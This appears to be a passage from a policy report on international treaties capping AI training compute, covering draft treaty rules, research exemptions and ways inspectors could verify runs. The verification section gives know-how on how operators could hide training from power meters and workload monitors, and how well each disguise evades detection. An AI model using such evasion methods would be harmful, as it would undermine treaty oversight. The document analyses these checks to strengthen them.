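The calculation is correct, but a team that trains with 16-bit numbers at a more typical 40 percent of peak would take two and a half times as long.

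| Training compute | 8-bit, 50 percent of peak | 16-bit, 40 percent of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit for post-training) | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (limit for any run) | 2 years | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues consider a banned training run on unmonitored chips impractical if it would take two years. That reasoning works for pre-training but much less well for post-training, where the limit is ten times lower. A group with 16 H100s could exceed that limit in about ten weeks by further training a published model.

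### Approval and carve-outs

For a run that needs approval, the government concerned must first send the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency, a report containing all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the training facility, and either can refuse or demand changes. This applies in every member state, so a Brazilian university would need American and Chinese consent for an experiment costing $7,000. Once training starts, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

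The inspectors also check that the run uses only methods on the agency's whitelist. A listed-activity rule usually restricts only what it lists, whereas here a new method is forbidden above 10^22 FLOP until the agency adds it to the list. Scientists could test the method in smaller runs, but these might not show how it behaves at a larger scale, which the agency would need to know before approving it.

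The agency may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The list does not name scientific research, so a physicist who wanted to study how very large models learn would need the Director-General to consider the work safe. The carve-out for safety evaluations may also be of limited use, since testing a finished model usually involves no training. It would mainly cover tests in which evaluators fine-tune a model to bring out hidden abilities.

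An earlier version of the treaty accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Article IV of that version set the same limits but let a run go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend this period as often as it liked by giving notice, but the government concerned could appeal against excessive delay. The later draft has no deadline, so an inspector could block a run by not responding.

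The earlier draft required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, for any exemption. In the later draft, the Director-General can grant one without a vote, but any Council member can veto it. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an exemption for a research programme it distrusted.

### Presumed to aim at superintelligence

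Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition. Their draft treaty therefore requires members to presume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence.

The presumption means inspectors don't have to prove the purpose of a training run. The draft provides no way to rebut it, so nobody could defend an unauthorised run as only research. Japan could call its whaling scientific until a court found otherwise, but under this treaty scientists would have to obtain an exemption before starting a run.

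The presumption matters because Article XII allows a member to take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the Executive Council reviews them afterwards. Bombing a university over an unlicensed protein model would plainly fail that test, but the presumption puts the model in the same legal category as a secret superintelligence project, and the state considering force must judge the difference between them.

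### Restricted research

Scher and colleagues accept the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress given earlier, threefold a year, but worry more about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If such advances continued, dangerous training would eventually be possible on home computers, which they doubt governments could or should monitor.

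Their draft therefore restricts some research regardless of how little compute it uses. Article VIII has four entries:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed;
- methods of spreading training over many sites that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the thresholds;
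- advances in making AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The agency classifies each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to the agency's review. They must prevent prohibited research and may not fund, teach or publish it. The draft explicitly permits work on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, provided that it does not advance general abilities. Any run above 10^22 FLOP still needs separate approval, even for these applications.

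The book version was much broader. Its Article VIII restricted any improvement to frontier training methods that made models more capable or more efficient, however slightly. It also restricted all research into forms of AI other than machine learning, and every method of distributed training. That last restriction would have covered hospitals developing a new way to train a diagnostic model together without pooling patient records. The article had no clause protecting applied work.

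The later wording is better, but the accompanying commentary undoes some of the improvement. In it, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". The article would permit a doctoral student's 5 percent improvement to a training algorithm, which is neither significant nor dramatic, but the commentary would prohibit it. Researchers could ask the agency for a ruling, but the agency may also change the categories unless either government vetoes the change.

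### One exempt laboratory

Miotti's 2023 treaty is shorter and in one respect stricter. It prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes, and makes no exception for existing models. A university that had downloaded Llama 3.1 405B to study it would have to delete its copy. For systems at or above 10^21 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they followed safeguards such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits.

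The treaty's members would also negotiate the creation of an international agency to study how to control very powerful AI. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Miotti does not say whether the agency could train models above the limit to get that evidence.

In a separate policy paper, Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body allowed to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.) *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, describes a similar plan by Tolga Bilge. It would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and cap that laboratory's own runs at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

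The argument for a shared laboratory is that competition makes companies neglect safety. Finke (2026) reasons in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a single project could divide its effort between new capabilities and safety research as its members thought best, without fear of a rival overtaking it. The project would also give scientists a place to study models that nobody else could lawfully train.

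Opponents reply that if nobody knows how to build such a system safely, it makes no difference who builds it. They argue that if the limit is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, every government will want an exemption for its own projects, and that otherwise the laboratory should not exceed it either. A ban without exceptions is also easier to explain to the public than one that spares a favoured institution. These objections are strong against a laboratory that races towards human-level AI, but weaker against one with its own ceiling, like Bilge's, because its staff could work slightly above the general limit and stop there. Finke adds that the laboratory might become powerful compared with any single member state, which would give governments a reason not to create it.

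### Audits instead of a ban

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty with no fixed ban. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

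A conditional treaty would suit researchers far better than a cap, since a large run could proceed unless auditors found a reason to stop it. But the treaty would rely heavily on tests of what models can do, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are immature. Britain's AI safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. Someone therefore has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If governments must prove danger, auditors will rarely have enough evidence to order a pause. If developers must prove safety, as Miotti and Wasil recommend, the treaty could become almost as restrictive as a ban.

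### Who may change the limits

A treaty body that controls the threshold also controls how much research is exempt. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research if delay would threaten security. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, which requires both governments to agree. Scher and colleagues present this requirement as a protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it also makes the rules harder to tighten. Either government could let an emergency reduction expire, even if algorithmic progress had made the old limit dangerous.

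The Council can also amend the treaty itself, and its amendments bind every member as soon as the Council agrees. Other states can only make recommendations. This would avoid the kind of delay that the ocean fertilisation amendment has faced since 2013, but it would also let two governments rewrite the obligations of all the others.

Miotti would have all member states review the thresholds in Geneva at least once a year, and would later make the new agency responsible for adjusting them. Neither draft has a method for calculating a new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad set of tasks and adjusting the threshold when a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. They would add a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

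### How the restrictions would end

Scher and colleagues would make their treaty permanent, with a review conference every three years. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) had several years of success and experts agreed that its methods worked. Governments might also first require strong controls on misuse and a carefully monitored global AI project. The treaty text contains none of these conditions, so the limits would stay until the Executive Council agreed to change them.

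A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond those of earlier treaties.

Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. He then graded possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap. In his table, "accuracy" means how well a condition tracks the actual fall in risk, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom it leaves each state.

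| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment. It scores best on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important criterion, but nobody has yet defined how much progress would be enough. He therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation to propose the conditions. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances,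 members could leave with four months' notice. He bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, because members would need time to respond to an outsider that was catching up.

The two plans favor opposite sides. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume training only has to withhold its agreement until the five-year term runs out. Companies could also spend the term preparing for its end. Under the permanent treaty, a government that wants the ban to continue can block any change, however strong the evidence of safety.

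The conditions for ending a ban also depend on research that the ban may prevent. Finke's example of a condition is that researchers can fully explain the outputs of a model above a certain level of capability. If reaching that level takes more than 10^24 FLOP, someone has to train a forbidden model to show that the ban is no longer needed. Scher and colleagues' carve-out procedure could allow this, but only if neither the United States nor China objected.

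### Lost benefits, concentrated power and the policing of ideas

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They answer that people could keep using existing models, and that governments would not tolerate a 10 percent chance of human extinction from any other technology. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more. These estimates are opinions, and even if they are accepted, they justify strong precautions but don't show that the limit should be 10^24 FLOP rather than 10^25 or 10^27. A limit set too low would delay medical and scientific work without improving safety. Scher and colleagues consider it far worse to set the limit too high, in which case it might fail completely.

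Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, openness and joint control by several states. But their draft starts with a Council of two, and its inspectors would see the code and data behind every sizeable training run worldwide. The book version kept information about declared runs within the agency unless it found a violation. The later draft passes all of this information to the American and Chinese governments, which makes cheating harder but gives both access to other countries' research.

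The research restrictions are the most contentious part, and Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "normally a bad idea". American and Chinese officials could enforce the restrictions by interviewing scientists, tracking where former AI researchers work, and placing auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge.

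The United States has controlled ideas before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government, and until 1996 export rules treated some methods of encryption as military goods. But the courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show a measure is politically possible, not that it will work. Nuclear secrecy also had the advantage that bombs require rare materials, whereas developing a better training algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers.

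### Political support in 2026

According to Scher and colleagues, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to halt AI development. Late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Finke considers public backing for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, but there is little polling elsewhere. He also reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible.

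Support within the industry became more explicit after the accidents of that summer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. A company can support these measures without accepting a fixed limit on training. The Associated Press reported that month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord he and six technology companies signed on 29 September relies on voluntary internal controls and outside auditors.

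The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Scher and colleagues had outlined a gradual route to their treaty that starts with joint declarations, secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and only then moves to negotiations on a ban. The incident channel resembles one of those early measures, but it is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

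## Checking which runs are exempt

An inspector visiting a laboratory that holds a research permit must establish four facts: whether the laboratory's chips are where it said and are the only ones it has, how much computation they did, whether the work was training or the use of a finished model, and why the laboratory did the work. Engineers have proposed or tested ways to establish everything except the reason. Most of the tests are recent, and several of the main experiments measured a single chip.

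### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three problems. Inspectors must stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, get every new chip into a monitored facility, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Inspectors already know about a laboratory that applies for an exemption, so they mostly need to monitor it. The other two problems matter because a developer who expects a refusal could train outside the monitored facilities.

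New chips are the easiest to track. Governments could keep a register that records each AI chip from the factory to the data centre, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The register is still a proposal without detailed rules.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that other records would identify the owners of much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Fewer chips have been located. The facilities Epoch AI has identified house only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total, but it looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would locate more.

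Analysts can reliably identify data centres in satellite images if the sites draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power some 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main clue is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that level and missed all four smaller ones.

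| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this power worldwide | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | No separate estimate | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 10 months |

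The strictest draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP. A site one-tenth the size of those that satellites can reliably detect could reach that total in a month, assuming it runs at 40 percent of peak speed.

As thresholds fall, detection fails before the other parts of enforcement. Smaller sites are harder to find because they employ fewer people who might report them, leave fewer permits and sales records, and require inspectors to rule out many more ordinary buildings. Electricity records are also ambiguous, since smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw a large, steady load too. A lower threshold may give inspectors more sites to visit, but it does not make chips already under observation harder to observe.

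These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but no one has published evidence of how small.

### Counting the computation

At a declared site, the simplest source of information about a run is the company that rents out the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large run, and that company checks the notification before granting access. Heim and colleagues compare this role to that of airlines and banks, which already verify identities for governments. The American remote-access rule also requires chip suppliers to ask who will use the computing power.

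The weak point is that many leading developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would therefore apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing. An inspector would still want a measurement that the company does not control.

A power meter is an obvious way to estimate how much computation a run used, because every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much an inspector can learn from a meter if the operator is trying to deceive them. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the values in the calculation. An inspector who doesn't know these details would struggle to infer the amount of computation from the energy used, much as seismologists struggled to estimate the yield of a nuclear test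 without knowing the local rock.

Even after confirming the declared work and its number format, the inspector could not use the meter to rule out hidden computation of up to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip runs some formats faster than the declared one. This is a cautious upper bound, and in practice the researchers hid at most 0.41 of capacity. Rerunning the declared work on the inspector's own hardware lowered the bound to 0.34. Further restrictions lowered it to 0.059, but some of them are assumptions about what a cheat would do.

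If the same ratios held for 1,000 H100s over 30 days, the inspector could not exclude the following amounts of hidden work:

- 3.0 × 10^24 operations with the meter and the confirmed declaration;
- 8.7 × 10^23 after rerunning the declared work;
- 1.5 × 10^23 with every restriction in place.

A meter could therefore help enforce a size limit of 10^24 FLOP at such a site only if combined with other checks. Kimpson and colleagues used the energy counters built into individual chips, so nobody yet knows whether the ratios hold for an external meter on a large cluster.

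### Telling training from other work

An inspector may also need to know whether a data centre that declared it only runs finished models is training one. Training leaves a recognisable pattern in a chip's power draw, partly because the chip regularly stops processing data to update the model's parameters. In a large cluster, the chips also alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results.

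*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) looks for such patterns in the readings that chips report about themselves. The operator's software passes on those readings and could falsify them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead uses a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a similar probe to look for anything unlike the declared work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a meter for a whole facility, which would be easier to install.

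| Study | Tested on | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 152 workloads; nine types of chip | 98 percent accuracy | 43 percent detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 17 language models and 25 other workloads on one H200 chip | 97 percent accuracy | 48 to 88 percent detected, or at least 98 percent with an added rule |
| Kimpson | One small model on one H200 chip | At least 99.9 percent of training flagged | The same |
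| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data | At least 96 percent detected | As low as 27 percent in five minutes, but at least 87 percent over a day |

The third row looks best partly because Kimpson did not test the disguise that had most reduced detection in the two earlier studies. When the researchers tried the most effective disguise from the simulated facility in small-scale training, they needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model. A cheat might accept that increase for a small run, but it would be a serious deterrent for a large one.

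Kimpson's method has an advantage for permits because the inspector needs recordings only of the work the operator has declared. It detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden in declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An alarm indicates undeclared work, but does not prove that the work was training or was forbidden. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions.

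A monitor that needs a recording of each kind of workload would suit a data centre that serves the same model every day. In a research laboratory the experiments change constantly, and each new kind would set off the alarm unless it had its own recording. The inspector would also have to watch the recordings being made, because if the operator has tampered with them, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure.

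The UN board also mentions devices that would monitor how chips communicate. Training one large model across many chips requires a lot of communication between them, so network readings could strengthen the evidence. The experiments with current probes measured only electricity, so they do not show how much network readings would add.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* warns that the line between training and use may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. For example, generating attempts during reinforcement learning is the same kind of computation as answering a user. A laboratory that claims a research exemption has usually already said that it is training a model, so confirming this does not tell the inspector whether the run deserves the exemption.

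### Rerunning part of a declared run

An inspector can check how a laboratory trained its model by repeating some of the training. Repeating all of it would be expensive. It would also be inconclusive, because two runs that start from different random numbers end with different but equally valid parameters, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains. Short stretches of training are more predictable. The laboratory saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between them. The inspector loads one copy, repeats the next few steps with the same data, and compares the result with the laboratory's record.

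*Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct computation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, because chips round and add numbers in different orders. An inspector who allows for this has to accept a near match, which leaves some room for undeclared changes.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn fixed the order of every addition and of all the training data for one model, so that each training step gives exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware. Gensyn trained the model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about four weeks. Anyone can repeat one of the roughly 81,000 steps on an ordinary computer, and many auditors together could cover the whole run.

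Training this way cost about five times as much as ordinary training. The run used 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, well below the 10^22 at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to use in training optimised for speed. It also finds that cryptographic proofs, which could confirm a computation without revealing its contents, remain too costly for routine large-scale training.

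Where rerunning works, an inspector can learn much more from it than from a meter. If a laboratory has permission to train a biology model without human virus genomes, the inspector can search the declared data for them, then rerun the training to confirm that those data produced the model. The inspector still cannot tell whether the laboratory later trained the model further on undeclared chips.

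### Judging the purpose

Two laboratories could run the same code on the same data, one to publish a study and the other to develop a product. The chip register, the meter and the rerun would give identical results for both. To tell them apart, an inspector has to rely on staff interviews, whistleblower reports, what each laboratory publishes and does with its model, and documents such as research plans and funding contracts.

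All of this evidence has limits. Applicants can write a plan to suit the assessor, as Japan's revised whaling programme suggested. Employees may know only their own part of a project or have several motives. Publications appear after training ends, and an honest experiment may produce nothing worth publishing.

A regulator can rely less on a run's purpose if an assessor judges that purpose once, before training, and the permit then sets terms that inspectors can check. The permit would name the site, chips, dates, maximum compute, data and training method. Any departure from these terms would be a breach, whatever the laboratory intended.

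A research exemption gives an inspector no declared terms to check, because a laboratory that believes it is exempt declares nothing. Under a size limit, the inspector needs to know only the amount of compute, but the runs that laboratories say are below the limit are the most likely to take place at small sites that nobody monitors.

### Confidentiality and small laboratories

A developer has to disclose its data, its code and saved copies of its model to let an inspector rerun its training. Gensyn published all three, but a company that did so would lose trade secrets, and a hospital might expose patient records. *Trusting What You Cannot See (2026)* proposes a partial solution for proprietary models, in which the checker repeats blocks of the training inside a protected area of a computer. The UN board agrees that such hardware already allows some confidential checks, but doubts that it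 would withstand every government's attempts to break in. The board suggests that rival states could jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive work.

Experts disagree about how hard it would be to build verification into the chips themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. External meters reveal less than a rerun does, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design of AI models, and even their parameters, from physical signals. A treaty would therefore have to restrict who may keep and analyse the meters' recordings.

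Small laboratories have less to spend on compliance. At Heim and Koessler's assumed price of computing, a fivefold overhead would raise the cost of a 10^22 FLOP run from about $7,000 to $35,000. Current probes need physical access to the chips and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, would probably require a continuous official presence. The UN board and Heim and colleagues both give the usual reply, that only the largest runs should be checked, but this protects small laboratories only while the threshold stays high.

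Governments could instead let small laboratories carry out permitted runs in a shared public data centre, which would pay for the meters and inspectors. The laboratories would avoid most of the expense, but they would have to wait for computing time and trust the centre's staff with unpublished research.

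## Testing research exemptions on example training runs

Most academic training runs use far less than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval. A research exemption therefore matters mainly to the few scientists whose experiments are unusually large or risky.

### How much compute researchers have

The newest survey of the computing power available to individual academics dates from April 2024. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers, mostly doctoral students, at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four chips for a few days per experiment. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85 percent had no budget for renting cloud computing, and 17 percent said they pre-trained models of less than 1 billion parameters. The sample is small, and it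 is not random because the team recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. More than two years later, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relies on this survey.

Four A100s running for a week at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 3 percent of the treaty's approval threshold. At the same 40 percent, reaching the three thresholds in that treaty would take:

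| Training compute | Four A100s | Eight H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 8 months | 37 days | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 years | 1 year | 3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 64 years | 10 years | 29 days |

A well-equipped group can still cross the lowest of these. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how fast academic hardware could train some published models, and the largest, Pythia-6.9B, would take 32 days on eight H100s. Its developers used about 300 billion tokens, so the total is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. (The team's tuned software ran the chips faster than the table assumes.)

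Academics' access to chips varies greatly. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four consumer graphics chips in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. Australian institutions had an average of 355 chips per 1,000 active users in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Grants can give a small group enough computing time to exceed the threshold. A commercial guide, Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, lists an Nvidia programme that gives academics up to 30,000 hours on an H100, enough for about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

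Recent papers on making models safer by fine-tuning them used very little compute. The experiments in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) took a total of 153 GPU-hours on A100s, which is less than 2 × 10^20 FLOP even if the chips ran at full speed. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports experiments on two H100s, which would need almost five months to reach 10^22 FLOP. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) used only one chip.

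Safety work at the pre-training stage takes more compute. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's pre-training data so that it starts out better aligned. A team that tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model would cross 10^22 FLOP after about 240 billion tokens, and would need a separate run for each data mixture it wanted to compare.

Interpretability research studies how a model's internal computations produce its output. It mostly uses finished models, although some researchers train smaller models to help interpret a large one. Scientific models range from AlphaFold 2, below all three thresholds, to Evo 2, above all three.

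Nobody has counted how many research projects cross each threshold. Based on the survey and these papers, a rough guess is that a few percent of academic projects include a run above 10^22 FLOP, and well under 1 percent include one above 10^23 FLOP. Perhaps a handful of groups worldwide exceed 10^24 FLOP in a year. The shares would be higher if a regulator added up all the runs in a project or included company laboratories.

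These low numbers partly reflect what scientists can afford. Two-thirds of the respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey rated their institution's computing at 3 out of 5 or lower. In an earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 57 percent of language-processing researchers said they had been unable to run experiments because they lacked computing resources. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that compute was not their main or only constraint. More of them named talent as important. Most AI research would continue under a threshold of 10^23, although some scientists would lose experiments they were only just becoming able to afford.

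### Five runs

Suppose a law bans all training of AI models except what one exemption allows. The five training runs below test how well different exemptions would work. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's assumed price of computing, and the last column is a judgement about what a sensible law would do.

| Run | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Sensible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
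| Small model: 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | University | 6 × 10^20 | $420 | No review |
| Open model: 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | Non-profit institute, which will publish it | 8.4 × 10^22 | $59,000 | No review |
| Genome model | University, which will publish it | 2 × 10^24 | $1.4 million | Review |
| Safety study: post-training of a large existing model | Non-profit group, which will keep it private | 3 × 10^23 | $210,000 | Review |
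| Company model for internal research | AI company | 5 × 10^26 | $350 million | Review, probably refusal |

The open model is harmless by current standards. Anyone can already download Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size that took 20 times as much compute to train. The genome model is about as large as Evo 2 and might help someone design a virus, depending on its training data. The safety study uses more than a third as much compute as DeepSeek apparently spent on post-training R1, so it could make an already capable model considerably better. The company's run is 13 times larger than the one that produced Llama 3.1 405B, and the staff cannot know in advance what the model will be able to do.

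### Where each exemption goes wrong

| Run | Universities exempt | Declared research exempt | Unreleased models exempt | Runs below 10^23 FLOP exempt | Permit for each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Free | Free | Free if unpublished | Free | Has to wait |
| Open model | Blocked | Free | Blocked | Free | Has to wait |
| Genome model | Free, no review | Free, no review | Blocked | Blocked | Reviewed |
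| Safety study | Blocked | Free, no review | Free, no review | Blocked | Reviewed |
| Company model | Blocked | Free, no review | Free, no review | Blocked | Reviewed |

An exemption for universities, like New York's, is easy to apply because a regulator can keep a list of accredited institutions. But it excludes the open model and the safety study only because non-profit groups train them, and it exempts the genome model regardless of its data. It also doesn't limit compute. At 40 percent of peak speed, the 10,000 H100s that the Swiss respondent expected could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month. A company could go further by paying a professor to train its model on the company's chips, unless the law also required the university to own or control the hardware and the results.

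A law that exempts declared research would exempt all five runs. The company could make the declaration honestly, because it does plan to use the model for research. The European Union's requirement that research be the "sole" purpose helps only if someone later checks what the company did with the model. Even a ban on later commercial use would be hard to enforce, because inspectors could seldom prove that engineers had applied what they learned from the model.

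An exemption for unreleased models has the most perverse results. It exempts the company's run, the largest of the five, and blocks the open model, which other scientists could have examined. The university's small model would become illegal if a student posted its parameters online so that others could check the results. Keeping a model private reduces misuse by outsiders, but it does not prevent theft, accidents during training, or the use of the model to speed up the company's next one.

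A size limit of 10^23 FLOP exempts the two harmless runs and blocks the company's. It also blocks the genome model and the safety study without giving the scientists a chance to explain. Moving the limit would only change which runs it misclassifies. At 10^22 it would block the open model, and at 10^24 it would exempt the safety study without review while still blocking the genome model. The safety group could also split its work into four runs of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to stay under the 10^23 limit, unless the law added up all post-training of the same model.

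A permit system is the only one of the five that can judge the genome model and the safety study on their merits. It handles the small runs badly, because a student who needs $420 of computing would have to wait for an official decision. If every academic had to apply, the assessors would spend most of their time on models that could not hurt anyone. The assessors could also misjudge the company's model.

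The size limit and the permit fail on different runs. If the law exempts everything below 10^23 FLOP and requires a permit above it, all five runs are treated sensibly. Five examples prove little, though, and fine-tuning Evo 2 on human viruses would not need a permit unless the law listed it separately.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

There is an argument for treating the safety study more leniently than the others. If large models are dangerous, someone has to learn how to control them, and some failures may appear only in large models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that if automated AI research passes a risk threshold, companies should have incentives to shift resources to making that research safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

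The difficulty is that the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful. For example, teaching Llama 3 to follow instructions made it safer and is also why people want to use it. *Alignment Pretraining* points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method with a low "safety tax", meaning one that is easy to add to their existing training and barely reduces the model's abilities. The methods most likely to help in practice may therefore look almost exactly like ordinary product development.

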